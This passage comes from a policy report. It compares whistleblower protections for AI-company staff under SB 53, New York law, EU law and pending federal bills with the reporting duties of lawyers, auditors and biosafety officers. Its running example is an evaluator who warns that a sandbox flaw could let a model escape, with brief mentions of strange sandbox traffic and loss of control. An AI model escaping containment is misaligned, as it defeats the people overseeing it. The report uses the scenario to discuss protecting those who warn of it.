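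If a company retaliates, the employee can sue. She must first show that her report probably contributed to her dismissal. The company then has to prove, by "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate reasons. This demanding standard helps employees in disputes like Beiermeister's, where the employer gives another reason for the dismissal. A court can order the company to stop retaliating while the case continues, and it must consider the chilling effect on other employees when deciding whether to do so. If the employee wins, the court may make the company pay her legal fees.

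### Did late changes weaken SB 53?

Earlier drafts of SB 53 protected more people. In July 2025, a California Assembly analysis described protections for "employees and contractors". By September, according to a later Assembly analysis, the bill had been changed to address opponents' concerns and protected only employees. The final text limits its special protections to employees whose jobs involve safety risks. Winshell (2025) argues in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted.

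The narrowing leaves out people who could easily see a danger first. An engineer who maintains the company's servers might notice strange traffic from a sandbox before any evaluator does. If her job doesn't include managing safety risks, she can't use the catastrophic-risk provision. A contractor who tests models for the company can't either, even if he does the same work as a covered employee.

Defenders of SB 53 can point out that the server engineer can still rely on California's general whistleblower statute, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, which protects employees who report legal violations. Under SB 53, these expressly include violations of the act itself. The act created new legal duties, such as complying with a published framework and not misleading the public about catastrophic risk, and any employee can report breaches of them. A California Assembly analysis calls the bill "very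 light-touch" and much narrower than the one Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, so a broader version might well have failed too.

The defenders are right that "illusion" is an overstatement. But their answer works only when someone has broken a rule. It doesn't help a server engineer who sees a danger the framework doesn't cover, and new dangers are likely to fall outside it.

### New York and the European Union

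New York has the best existing American law for the evaluator, though it wasn't written for AI. Section 740 of the state's Labor Law, as in force since January 2022, protects workers who report an activity they reasonably believe poses a "substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety". They don't need to identify a violation or show that 50 people might die. The section also covers former employees and independent contractors, and protects people who refuse to take part in the dangerous activity. An engineer whose professional code told her not to approve unsafe work could therefore rely on it if she refused.

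Section 740 usually requires a worker to make a good-faith effort to tell her employer before going to a public body, with exceptions such as an imminent and serious danger. The evaluator has already told her manager. Her main difficulty is that the section mostly helps people employed in New York, and most frontier AI staff are in California. New York's own frontier AI law, the RAISE Act, takes effect in January 2027 and has no whistleblower section, but section 740 should protect workers who report violations of it.

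The European Union's Whistleblower Directive covers a wider group, including job applicants, volunteers, and people who work for a company's contractors or suppliers. It protects people who report breaches of EU law in listed areas, and the EU's AI Act added breaches of its own rules to that list from 2 August 2026. A July 2026 amendment delayed the AI Act's rules on high-risk systems but doesn't appear to have delayed this protection.

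The directive covers only reports connected to lawbreaking, but it accepts a looser connection than most American laws do. A person may report a reasonable suspicion that a breach is very likely to occur, or conduct that defeats the purpose of a rule without technically breaking it. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", which can include loss of control. An evaluator in the company's Paris office could report that her employer was about to neglect this duty. The company might reply that the AI Act exempts testing before a model goes on the market, and the EU's courts have not yet settled how far that exemption extends.

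In November 2025 the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, opened an online channel where people can report breaches of the AI Act anonymously. A researcher in San Francisco could use it too, but European law would probably do little to protect her if her employer found out and fired her.

### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced the federal *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in May 2025 with five co-sponsors from both parties. It would protect current and former employees and contractors, and unlike SB 53, it isn't limited to people with safety jobs. They could report to a regulator, law enforcement, any member of Congress, or someone inside the company with the power to act.

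They could report violations of federal law, security lapses that might let someone steal advanced AI, and any "failure to appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger that AI poses to public safety, public health or national security. The bill sets no minimum number of deaths. According to Sayidali and colleagues, courts have not read "substantial and specific" as requiring employees to wait for a catastrophe. Bullock and Arnold expect highly speculative fears to still fail the test.

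Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act Suggestions & Policy Analysis*, want Congress to delete the words about an employer's failure to respond. They argue that an employee would have to show both that the danger existed and that the response was inadequate, and that a company could call any cosmetic measure an appropriate response. No other federal whistleblower law uses the phrase, so courts might take years to settle what it means.

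This objection is mostly right, though it somewhat overstates the burden of proof. The bill protects reports of conduct that an employee "reasonably believes" is a violation, so she wouldn't have to prove that the company's response was inadequate. But read strictly, the bill could leave the earliest and most useful warning unprotected. When an employee first tells her manager about a danger, the company hasn't yet had a chance to respond, so she arguably isn't reporting a failure to respond. The evaluator in the example is in a better position because her manager has already decided to go ahead with the test.

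The "security vulnerability" provision might also help her, but only on a strained reading. It covers lapses that could let a person acquire advanced AI "by theft or other means". A hole in a sandbox lets the model get out, but that doesn't let another person acquire it unless the model might copy itself to someone else's computer.

An employee who won would get her job back, double back pay with interest, and damages that include her legal costs. No contract could waive these rights, so an exit agreement like OpenAI's old one couldn't take them away. But double back pay is worth less in AI than it sounds, because a good researcher may find another job within weeks and courts normally subtract what she earns there. Her main loss is the $1.25 million in unvested shares. Gitau and colleagues say the case law on unvested equity is unsettled, and they want the bill to cover such equity explicitly.

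They also want the bill to bar employers from using an employee's immigration status to retaliate. A foreign researcher on an H-1B, a common American work visa, generally has up to 60 days after losing her job to find a new sponsor or leave the country. The bill also wouldn't protect an employee of a nonprofit that tests a company's model under an unpaid partnership if the company retaliated, because she is neither the company's employee nor its contractor.

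### Can Congress pass it?

In June 2026, Grassley and the Democratic senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the defence bill that Congress passes every year. Sayidali and colleagues considered this the proposal's best chance of a vote. In November, lawmakers were still pressing to add measures to the defence bill. If the amendment fails and Congress doesn't pass the original bill before its term ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

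They would be starting again in a different Congress. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Democrats won majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. A bill backed by three Republican and three Democratic senators could survive that change better than most.

The broader federal AI bills have offered employees less protection. The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft from 2026, would protect employees and contractors only when they report violations of federal law, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). The FRONTIER Act, which followed in July, would have let members of the public report incidents to a new federal official, but it had no whistleblower protection, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong. The act would also have overridden SB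 53, which might have left some Californian employees with less protection than before.

By December, Congress had a revised FRONTIER Act and two new proposals, the MONITOR Act and a draft SAFE AI Act. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that all three would let the government block dangerous models and that none would override stronger state laws. Their comparison doesn't mention protection for employees.

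These bills could still help whistleblowers indirectly. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies. If they were federal employees, the 1989 law would protect them when they reported a substantial and specific danger. A company evaluator who reported the same danger might not be protected. New safety rules would also create new violations to report. After the Hugging Face attack, Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted the FRONTIER Act to include language on containing AI models (Kelley (2026), in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*). If federal law required secure sandboxes, the company evaluator could report an insecure one even under a statute that covers only lawbreaking.

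| Law or bill | Status in early December 2026 | Would it protect the evaluator's warning to the government? |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | In force | If she reasonably fears a catastrophe, or the test breaches SB 53 or the company's framework |
| New York, section 740 | In force | Probably, if she works in New York |
| EU directive and AI Act | In force | Possibly, if she works in the EU and can point to a likely breach |
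| AI Whistleblower Protection Act and defence amendment | Proposed | Probably, because her manager has dismissed a specific danger |
| Great American AI Act | Draft | Only if she reports a violation of federal law |
| FRONTIER Act, July version | Since revised | No |

### Do protection and rewards produce reports?

The best-known study of who exposes corporate wrongdoing suggests that money matters more than job protection. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), by Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales, examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed about 17% of the frauds that did not come to light through the companies themselves, more than auditors or the financial regulator did.

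Dyck and colleagues found that employees exposed 41% of the frauds in healthcare, but only 14% elsewhere. Healthcare companies get much of their money from the government, and the False Claims Act lets a person who exposes fraud against the government keep a share of the money recovered, typically 15% to 30%. Fraud may also be easier for employees to spot in healthcare, so the reward might not explain the whole gap. The study found no sign, however, that the job protections in Sarbanes-Oxley had increased employee reporting.

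Later research mostly supports rewards. Aiyesha Dey, Jonas Heese and Gerardo Pérez-Cavazos (2021) found that stronger financial incentives under the False Claims Act led to more whistleblower lawsuits, and that the government joined a larger share of them. If the incentives had mainly attracted weak claims, that share should have fallen. Philip Berger and Heemin Lee (2022) estimated that a later Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) reward programme made accounting fraud 12% to 22% less likely at companies newly exposed to whistleblower rewards. The SEC has paid more than $2.2 billion to 444 whistleblowers, according to Bullock and Arnold. The average is about $5 million each, but a few very large awards raise it.

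Retaliation is common even where it is illegal. In the cases Dyck and colleagues studied where the employee's name became public, 82% said they had been fired, had quit under pressure or had seen their duties change significantly. Legal complaints also rarely succeeded in the early years of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, when only 3.6% of employees won at the first stage, according to law professor Richard Moberly. Gitau and colleagues cite complaints from senators that the Labor Department had dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 cases, many because the employee worked for a subsidiary. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would send complaints through the same department under a similar procedure, although an employee could go to court if the department hadn't decided within 180 days.

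Nearly all this evidence concerns fraud, where investigators can trace the money afterwards. Car safety is a closer comparison. Kim Gwang-ho, a Hyundai engineer, reported engine defects to American regulators in 2016 and lost his job. In 2021 he received more than $24 million, a share of the penalties that Hyundai and its affiliate Kia had paid. He reported a physical danger, but he could cite engines that had already failed as evidence.

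Rewards would be harder to arrange for the evaluator. They are usually paid out of a fine, and if her warning prevents an escape, there may be no fine. Even if California shared SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million with her at the SEC's rates of 10% to 30%, she would get $100,000 to $300,000, well short of the $1.25 million in shares she could lose. A reward based on damage could also tempt people to wait until a problem got worse. A fixed payment for a warning that independent experts judged well founded would not depend on a fine or give people a reason to wait, though somebody would have to fund it and choose the experts.

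From January 2027, SB 53 requires California's attorney general to publish an annual report with anonymised information about the reports from AI employees that the office has reviewed. A low number would be hard to interpret, because employees might have seen few dangers or might have been afraid to report them. It would help if companies published how many reports they received through their anonymous internal channels. Many internal reports and almost none to the attorney general would suggest that companies were fixing the problems, or that employees didn't trust the law enough to report outside the company.

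## When must lawyers and auditors report their own client?

Most of the laws covered so far allow employees to report a danger but don't require them to. Lawyers and auditors, however, sometimes have to report lawbreaking by their clients. American lawyers who do securities work for public companies must take strong evidence of lawbreaking to the board if executives don't deal with it, and may then tell the SEC, the financial regulator. Auditors must make sure the SEC finds out about illegal acts, but only those that distort a company's accounts. The SEC has punished auditors who stayed silent, but by mid-2022 it had never brought a case against a lawyer for breaking the reporting rule.

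### Enron and section 307

Enron, a Houston energy company, hid debts and losses in partnerships run by its finance chief. In August 2001 Sherron Watkins, a vice president, warned the chairman, Kenneth Lay, that the company could collapse in accounting scandals. Lay asked Vinson & Elkins, Enron's main outside law firm, to look into her concerns, although Watkins had objected that the firm had worked on some of the deals. The firm reported in October that it saw no need for a wider investigation. Enron filed for bankruptcy on 2 December.

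A company's lawyers represent the company, but they take instructions from executives, who can replace them. In July 2002 Senator John Edwards complained that corporate lawyers "sometimes forget who their client is" (quoted in *Remarks by Commissioner Lee at PLI's Corporate Governance*, a 2022 speech by Allison Herren Lee, then an SEC commissioner). Later that month the president signed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Section 307 required the SEC to set minimum standards for lawyers who represent public companies before it, including a duty to report evidence of lawbreaking to successively higher levels of the company (up-the-ladder reporting).

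### What a lawyer must do under Part 205

The SEC's rules for lawyers, 17 CFR Part 205, took effect in August 2003 and apply to both outside and in-house lawyers. Suppose a lawyer helping to draft a company's annual report finds emails showing that the head of sales backdated contracts, moving $40 million of revenue into the wrong year.

Under the text published by the SEC (2012), her duty begins when she has credible evidence from which it would be "unreasonable" for a competent lawyer not to conclude that a material violation is reasonably likely. This is a fairly high threshold, because a lawyer can stay silent if a competent colleague could reasonably not reach that conclusion. The violation may be past, current or about to happen, and can be a breach of securities law, of the duties that directors and officers owe the company, or something similar. The emails would almost certainly qualify.

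She must report them "forthwith" to the company's chief legal officer, or to both him and the chief executive. The chief legal officer must then make whatever inquiry he reasonably thinks appropriate. If he decides there was no violation, he must tell her why. Otherwise he must take all reasonable steps to get the company to stop the violation or put it right, and tell her what the company has done.

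If she doesn't get an appropriate response within a reasonable time, she must take the evidence to the board's audit committee, a group of independent directors who oversee the accounts. If the company has no audit committee, she must go to another committee of independent directors or to the full board. She can skip the executives if reporting to them would be futile, for example because the chief legal officer helped with the backdating.

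If the directors also fail to act, she must explain to everyone she reported to why she finds the response inadequate, and her duty to report ends there. She may then give the SEC confidential information, without the company's consent, to prevent a violation likely to cause substantial financial injury to the company or its investors, or to repair the damage from such a violation in which the company used her services. She may also do so to stop the company lying to an SEC investigation, but the permitted reasons don't include preventing physical injury to the public.

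The rules also let lawyers and companies stop the process early. A junior lawyer has done her duty once she tells her supervising lawyer, though she may go further if he fails to act. A company can set up a special compliance committee, and a lawyer who reports to it doesn't have to judge its response. With the board's consent, the company can also have another lawyer review the evidence. If he advises that he could properly argue a "colorable defense" (one that isn't frivolous), that can count as an appropriate response, even if the $40 million stays in the wrong year.

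### How Model Rule 1.13 differs

The American Bar Association (ABA) writes model rules of professional conduct, which bind lawyers only where a state adopts them. Rule 1.13 covers lawyers for any organisation, including private companies and charities, and requires them to act when they know of a violation that is likely to injure the organisation substantially. They must refer the matter to a higher authority, up to the board if the case warrants it, unless they reasonably conclude that this isn't necessary. Knowledge is a harder test to meet than Part 205's "reasonably likely", but the Oregon State Bar explains that it can be inferred from circumstances and that a lawyer can't ignore the obvious.

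The American Bar Association's *Rule 1.13* allows an organisation's lawyer to report outside it only if its highest authority insists on a clear violation of law, or fails to deal with one, and she reasonably believes the violation is reasonably certain to cause the organisation substantial injury. Even then, she may reveal only what is needed to prevent that injury. The rule protects the client, so the public benefits only when its interests coincide with the client's.

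States have changed this part of the rule. The version described by the D.C. Bar doesn't give lawyers more freedom to disclose a client's secrets. The Missouri Supreme Court's *Supreme Court Rules* let a lawyer resign if her client's board insists on breaking the law, but don't permit her to report it outside the organization.

The model rule is stricter than Part 205 when a lawyer believes that her client fired her for reporting. She must make sure the organisation's highest authority knows about the firing, according to the American Bar Association's *Organization as Client* (2022), whereas Part 205 only permits her to tell the board. The model rule's requirement makes it harder for executives to fire a lawyer for reporting without the directors hearing about it.

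Lawyers have a separate rule for physical danger. The ABA's Rule 1.6 allows a lawyer to reveal a client's secrets to prevent reasonably certain death or substantial bodily harm, even if the client has broken no law. Some states, including Illinois, require this disclosure. This is the closest lawyers come to an engineer's duty to the public, but the "reasonably certain" standard would exclude most early warnings.

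### The noisy withdrawal proposal

In November 2002 the SEC proposed stricter requirements than it eventually adopted. If the directors didn't respond appropriately to a continuing or imminent violation that was likely to cause substantial financial injury, an outside lawyer would have had to resign and tell the SEC within one business day that she had withdrawn for "professional considerations". She would also have had to disown any document she had helped to file and now believed was misleading. A lawyer employed by the company could have kept her job but would also have had to disown such documents.

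Lawyers called this a "noisy withdrawal". The notice wouldn't have described the violation, but the SEC would have known where to start looking.

The ABA and many law firms objected that the rule would undermine confidentiality. They argued that lawyers' advice prevents a lot of lawbreaking, and that lawyers can advise well only if clients tell them everything. If an executive knew that his lawyer might have to alert the regulator, he would tell her less or not ask her at all, and the company might then break the law more often. Opponents also said the rule would conflict with states' confidentiality rules.

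The SEC adopted the duty to report inside the company in January 2003 and asked for more comments on its withdrawal proposal. It also proposed an alternative under which the company, not the lawyer, would disclose the resignation. It never adopted either proposal.

The argument for confidentiality is strong when a client wants help with something it has already done, but much weaker when the lawyer's own work is part of an ongoing fraud. Lee quotes Linda Chatman Thomsen, a former SEC enforcement director, who said that legal privileges are justified because they encourage better conduct, so there is little reason for them to protect advice that helps a fraud continue. Clients already can't count on complete secrecy, because Part 205 lets a lawyer go to the SEC, though they may reasonably guess that very few lawyers ever will.

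*Legal and Ethical Duties of Lawyers After Sarbanes-Oxley* (Cramton, Cohen and Koniak, 2004) discusses the catalogue retailer Spiegel, whose case shows what the SEC gave up by not requiring noisy withdrawal. For most of 2002 Spiegel withheld an annual report that would have revealed doubts about its survival. Its outside lawyers told it to file, but when it didn't, they neither resigned nor alerted the SEC. Reporting up the ladder again would probably have achieved little, because the people at the top had made the decision. A noisy withdrawal would have alerted the SEC, which could overrule them.

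### What an auditor must do under section 10A

Congress had already imposed something like a noisy withdrawal on auditors. Section 10A of the Securities Exchange Act, which it added in 1995, sets out these steps in the U.S. Code:

1. An audit firm that finds signs of an illegal act works out whether one probably occurred and how it could affect the accounts. At this stage, the act doesn't have to look significant.
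2. The firm tells the right level of management as soon as practicable and makes sure the audit committee knows, unless the act is clearly inconsequential.
3. The firm reports its conclusions directly to the board if three conditions hold. The act must have a material effect on the accounts, management and the board must have failed to put it right in good time, and the failure must be serious enough that the firm expects to resign or depart from its standard audit report.
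4. The company has one business day to notify the SEC and send the firm a copy of the notice.
5. If the copy doesn't arrive in time, the firm must send its own report to the SEC within one more business day. It can also resign, but it still has to send the report.

If the auditor in the $40 million case reported to the board on a Monday, the SEC would hear from the company by Tuesday or from the auditor by Wednesday. By comparison, OpenAI took weeks to report the Medicare breach. But the deadlines apply only to the last two steps, so an auditor could spend months deciding whether the backdating was illegal or whether management's response was good enough.

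Nobody can bring a private lawsuit against the firm over what it writes in such a report. The SEC can fine a firm that wilfully fails to send one.

Congress could demand more of auditors than of lawyers because an auditor vouches for the client's accounts to investors, while a lawyer advises the client. In 1984 the Supreme Court refused to give auditors' working papers the kind of protection that lawyers' papers get, because an auditor serves as a "public watchdog". A company that hires an auditor knows that outsiders will rely on the audit, so it has less reason to see a report to the regulator as a betrayal.

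### The international accountants' standard

The International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants (IESBA) has a broader standard, in effect since July 2017, that covers auditors, other accountants who serve clients, and accountants employed by companies. According to IESBA's *Post-Implementation Review* (2026), regulators had complained after Enron and similar scandals that confidentiality rules kept accountants from reporting lawbreaking to the authorities, and that auditors who found it often simply resigned.

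IESBA's *Responding to Non-Compliance with Laws and Regulations* (2016) covers fraud and breaches of laws on public health and safety, the environment and data protection. An auditor who suspects a breach must first understand what happened, then discuss it with management, generally at least one level above the people involved. If she thinks management is involved, she goes to the board or its equivalent. She must advise management or the board to correct the breach, prevent it if it hasn't happened yet, or report it where the law or the public interest requires.

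She then decides whether the public interest requires further action. The test is whether a reasonable and informed outsider, knowing what she knew at the time, would probably think she had acted appropriately. She may tell an authority without breaching confidentiality, even if no law requires her to. One of the standard's examples is a company that is likely to sell products harmful to public health. If a seriously harmful breach is imminent, she may go to the authority immediately. She may also withdraw, but that doesn't replace other action she ought to take. If her successor asks, she must pass on what she found unless the law forbids it.

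Section 10A makes reporting compulsory, but only in a narrow set of cases. The international standard is broader and lets the accountant decide whether to report to an outside authority. She is supposed to consider whether the law would protect her from retaliation and whether any authority could act on the information. Both considerations are sensible, but they also make it easy to justify staying silent.

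| Duty | What triggers it | Deadline | Reporting to an outside authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part 205 | Strong evidence of a material violation | First report "forthwith" | Optional |
| Model Rule 1.13 | Knowledge of a violation likely to injure the organisation substantially | None fixed | Optional, and some states don't allow it |
| Section 10A | An illegal act with a material effect on the accounts that nobody has put right | One business day for each notice to the SEC | Compulsory |
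| International standard | A known or suspected breach of relevant laws, unless clearly inconsequential | "Timely" | Optional, unless another law requires it |

### How often do professionals use these duties?

Auditors rarely reach the last steps of section 10A. The SEC had received six reports by December 1999, according to *Securities Exchange Act* (2000) by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress. The total had reached 29 by 15 May 2003, according to GAO's *Securities Exchange Act* (2003). The SEC's *Supporting Statement* for Rule 10A-1 gives an average of about five a year over 29 years, or roughly 145 in all.

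The reports that did arrive were useful. Of the 29 companies in the 2003 count, the SEC had taken action against 8, was still investigating 10, and had closed the other 11 cases without formal action, sometimes because the company had fixed the problem after talking to the SEC.

The low number of reports has two possible explanations. The American accountants' institute told GAO that companies usually deal with an illegal act once an auditor raises it, and the SEC thinks the duty gives auditors extra leverage over management. If so, the duty could be working well even though few reports reach the SEC. But auditors may also miss illegal acts, or avoid concluding that an act was illegal. In the last fiscal year before GAO's 2003 report, about 140 of the SEC's roughly 600 enforcement cases (23%) involved accounting or auditing. The SEC was receiving about seven section 10A reports a year at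 the time, so it must have learned of most accounting problems in other ways.

Counting the illegal acts that auditors raise with audit committees would help settle this, because the SEC receives reports only of the cases that companies failed to fix.

By May 2003, the SEC had brought seven actions against auditors for failing to report under section 10A. Six had settled, and in five of those the auditors accepted suspensions of one to ten years from practising before the SEC.

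Lee said in March 2022 that the SEC had never brought a case finding that a lawyer had broken Part 205's reporting rule, and that an unenforced rule "may fairly be said to be no rule at all". That June, *“Minimum Standards” for Lawyers Practicing Before the SEC* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2022) reported that the SEC had never even alleged a violation. Simon Lorne, a senior corporate lawyer, had already warned that law firms' compliance procedures had probably fallen into disuse (Lorne, in *Reflections on the Lawyer’s Duty of Confidence*). The rule was still in force in February 2025.

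Perhaps lawyers obey the rule. It would be hard to tell, because the evidence is mostly in confidential conversations between lawyer and client, and neither has much reason to reveal that the lawyer stayed silent. Investors can't sue over a breach, since only the SEC can enforce Part 205. Lee suggested requiring lawyers to keep records that support their advice, which would give investigators something to check. She also thought state bars lacked the resources, and perhaps the expertise, to do the job instead.

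There is also little evidence on the international standard, which IESBA began reviewing in April 2026. Accountancy Europe's *IESBA’s NOCLAR Post‑Implementation Review* (2026) found that 14 of 23 European jurisdictions had adopted it fully and two partly, but these figures don't show whether accountants there report more breaches. The Association of Chartered Certified Accountants (ACCA), a global body based in Britain, has seen no trend in reports or complaints, according to its *IESBA Post-Implementation Review (PIR) Survey* (2026).

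ACCA gave five examples of enforcement, all ending in expulsion. One student had taken £90,000 from an employer, and one partner had failed to make sure that a client paid about £180,000 in sales tax. Another accountant had raised the complaint in four of the cases. But as ACCA describes them, it expelled these people for their own misconduct, not for failing to report someone else's. A finance director who reports a trainee for theft also runs much less risk than an accountant who reports her biggest client.

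Most questions to ACCA's British advice service about the standard concern money laundering, which accountants must by law report to the authorities if they suspect it. This suggests that accountants pay more attention to a duty backed by law, though money laundering may just come up more often. Australia's standard-setter, APESB (2026), says people are still unsure how the standard fits with money-laundering and whistleblower law.

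### Why auditors' duties work better

The law defines when lawyers and auditors must report, which keeps out weak reports and makes strong ones harder to dismiss. An auditor who finds backdated revenue can point to the law and doesn't have to persuade the board that backdating is dangerous. But a legal threshold misses harmful conduct that is legal, and it can be met too late. By the time an auditor has established all three of section 10A's conditions, investors may already have lost their money.

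Part 205 and section 10A both specify who should receive each report, so a nervous employee doesn't have to work out whether the audit committee is the right place to go. Under the international standard, accountants have to choose the authority themselves. Nine years after the standard took effect, ACCA still wants more guidance on how much evidence justifies a report and how quickly to make it.

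The deadlines are probably the biggest practical difference. The SEC can prove that an auditor missed a one-day deadline by comparing two dates. To show that a lawyer waited longer than a "reasonable time", it would need to know what she had seen, what the executives had told her and whether she was right to believe them.

The SEC can bar both lawyers and auditors from practising before it, which would end many of their careers. It has used that power against auditors who didn't report a client, but not against lawyers who didn't, so the power itself doesn't explain the difference in results between the two professions.

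### Who pays the auditor?

Section 10A had applied to Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, since 1996. In 2000 Enron paid the firm about $52 million, including $25 million for the audit and $27 million for consulting and other work. Andersen partners met in February 2001 to discuss whether to keep Enron as a client. They talked about its risky accounting and that its fees might reach $100 million a year, and decided to keep it. A few weeks later, after Enron complained, Andersen removed Carl Bass from Enron's work. Bass was an in-house expert who had objected to some of the accounting.

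Money may not have been the only reason for these decisions. But to reach the last step of section 10A, Andersen would have had to conclude that a client paying it $52 million was breaking the law and refusing to stop. Andersen was certain to lose those fees if it took that step, but it might never be punished for staying silent.

A jury convicted Andersen in June 2002 of obstructing justice by destroying Enron documents, and the firm stopped practising before the SEC that August. Companies filed about 2,800 notices of a change of auditor that fiscal year, and GAO attributes roughly half of them to Andersen's exit. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, after the firm had collapsed. Because the conviction was for destroying documents and not for failing to report Enron, the collapse doesn't show that section 10A's penalties deter anyone.

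Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which put the audit committee, made up of independent directors, in charge of hiring, paying and overseeing the auditor. The act also bars audit firms from selling most consulting services to companies they audit and requires the lead partner to rotate off after five years. These rules remove much of the leverage Enron's executives had over Andersen, but the money still comes from the company, and the committee can still choose a more agreeable firm.

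Congress made no similar change for lawyers. Executives still choose most of a company's lawyers, and law firms compete for their business. Lee quotes one observer's warning that a lawyer who just says no will "never make it."

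## What gives biosafety officers and other safety officers their authority?

Auditors check a company from outside, but the rules for much dangerous work also require the organisation to appoint an employee to watch over it. This in-house safety officer is the closest equivalent in older fields to safety staff at an AI company. Safety officers have the most authority when work can't legally go ahead without their approval or presence. American biosafety officers mostly lack this authority. They inspect, advise and report, while other people decide whether an experiment goes ahead. The officers responsible for radiation, medicines and the most dangerous pathogens have more authority. Europe's data protection officers can't stop the work they oversee, but they are unusually hard to fire.

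### The biosafety officer

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest public funder of biomedical research, requires institutions that take its money and work with genetically engineered material to follow its safety rules, the NIH Guidelines. Companies that take no NIH money may follow them voluntarily.

Biologists grade laboratories from biosafety level 1, for microbes that rarely harm healthy people, to level 4, for viruses such as Ebola. According to NIH (2024), an institution must appoint a biosafety officer if it does genetic engineering research at level 3 or 4, or grows engineered organisms in volumes above 10 litres. It also needs one for research on gene drives, which are genetic changes designed to spread through a whole population. A university that does none of this does not have to appoint one. Middle Tennessee State University (2025) had no biosafety officer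 when it drafted its latest safety manual.

The officer inspects laboratories, investigates accidents, writes emergency plans for spills, and advises researchers on safety and security. She also sits on the institutional biosafety committee, which must have at least five members, including two outsiders who represent the local community. Researchers can't start most of the riskier experiments until the committee approves them, so the power to refuse belongs to the committee rather than to the officer alone. No member may review a project they work on or have a direct financial interest in.

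Suppose the ventilation starts to fail in a level 3 laboratory where a team is growing engineered tuberculosis bacteria, and the lead researcher wants to finish the experiment. The biosafety officer can advise him to stop, and she must report any significant problem to the committee and the institution. But the duties NIH lists for her don't include shutting down a laboratory. Some universities give their officers that power, but at others she has to find somebody who has it.

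The biosafety officer has no duty to tell NIH either. The lead researcher, the committee and the institution must report significant accidents, illnesses and violations to NIH within 30 days. But according to NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy*, laboratories must immediately report a clear exposure at biosafety level 2, and even a possible exposure at level 3 or 4. If none of the three reported, the officer would still have met her own obligations by reporting internally.

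The institution also has a lot of control over the committee. At Virginia Tech, for example, the senior vice president for research appoints the committee's members and chair. Someone in that job presumably also wants the university to do more research. Outsiders can at least see some of what committees do, because institutions must publish the minutes of meetings held since June 2025. Public membership lists include the officer's contact details, according to CITI Program's *NIH Reinforces Transparency in Biosafety Oversight with New IBC Requirements*.

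Biosafety officers have a professional association, ABSA International, which offers two voluntary credentials. Registered Biosafety Professionals must pass a review of their education and experience, and Certified Biological Safety Professionals must also pass an exam. In a letter to NIH, ABSA International (2026) strongly opposed making credentials compulsory for biosafety officers. It argued that many people can't qualify until mid-career, that some can't afford to, and that a small institution may need only a part-time officer. Professional bodies usually have a financial interest in compulsory credentials, which gives ABSA's opposition some credibility, although a requirement might also have disqualified some of its own members from their jobs.

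### What the 2026 overhaul would change

NIH began rewriting its biosafety rules in September 2025 and published a draft policy on 19 August 2026. It took comments until 19 October and had planned to publish the final policy that autumn. The policy would take effect six months after publication, so the current Guidelines should apply until at least April 2027.

The draft in NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) covers dangerous organisms, engineered or not. NIH rules would therefore require a biosafety officer for the first time at a laboratory that studies ordinary tuberculosis bacteria at biosafety level 3. The draft drops the 10-litre trigger for requiring an officer, but an institution without one would have to assign the officer's duties to another official. Every institution would also have to send NIH a written assurance stating who is responsible for safety, and NIH would have to approve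 it at least every four years.

The biggest change is to reporting. Institutions would have to notify NIH of serious incidents within 24 hours and send a full report within 30 days. They would also have to publish every incident report, including those too minor to send to NIH, and keep it online for at least five years. They could report near misses confidentially to a new national centre, and NIH promises not to use those reports against an institution unless the incident caused an infection or a release into the environment. This division is sensible because people are more willing to describe a near miss when they can't lose a grant over it.

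The draft would barely expand the officer's powers. She would have an explicit vote on the committee and would check that researchers kept to its conditions, but her listed duties still don't include stopping work. In its summary of a meeting with a microbiologists' professional society, NIH (2026) recorded a suggestion to give officers more power and autonomy instead of requiring NIH's approval for certain experiments. The draft does let a committee delegate the review of lower-risk research to a single member, who could be the officer. She could then approve that research faster, but this wouldn't help her deal with the failing ventilation.

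For the riskiest experiments, the government has taken the decision away from institutions. *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026) describes a White House policy of 28 July that restricts "dangerous gain-of-function" research, broadly, work that could make a pathogen more harmful. Under that policy, such an experiment couldn't proceed solely because a local officer considered it safe enough.

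### The Responsible Official

American law is stricter about "select agents", which are listed pathogens and toxins that could cause mass harm, such as anthrax and the Ebola virus. Nobody may hold them without registering with the government, and every registered institution must name a Responsible Official. The regulations on eCFR require the government to approve this person after a security check. The official must be physically present at the site, have authority to act for the institution, have every registered space inspected each year, and make sure the institution corrects any faults.

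The Federal Select Agent Program's *Responsible Official Resource Manual* describes what "authority" should mean in practice. Staff have to recognise that she can enforce the rules. She needs access to senior managers and the ability to make budget decisions or influence them, for example to get containment equipment repaired. This matters because a safety officer who can order a repair but can't get anyone to pay for it has achieved very little. In the tuberculosis example, a Responsible Official would be in a much better position to get the ventilation fixed. (Tuberculosis isn't a select agent, so she would have this power only over a laboratory that handled something on the list.)

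She also has to report some things to the government herself. If a procedure for killing a pathogen fails and she can't work out why, she must tell the authorities immediately. She must also give staff the numbers of two government hotlines that take anonymous reports, so they can report without going through her if she is the problem.

An institution that works with select agents needs its responsible official more than a university needs its biosafety officer. If she leaves, the institution must notify the government at once, and it may keep using select agents only if it appoints another approved person. Her threat to resign would therefore be quite serious, but less so if the institution already has an approved alternate.

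### Three other designs

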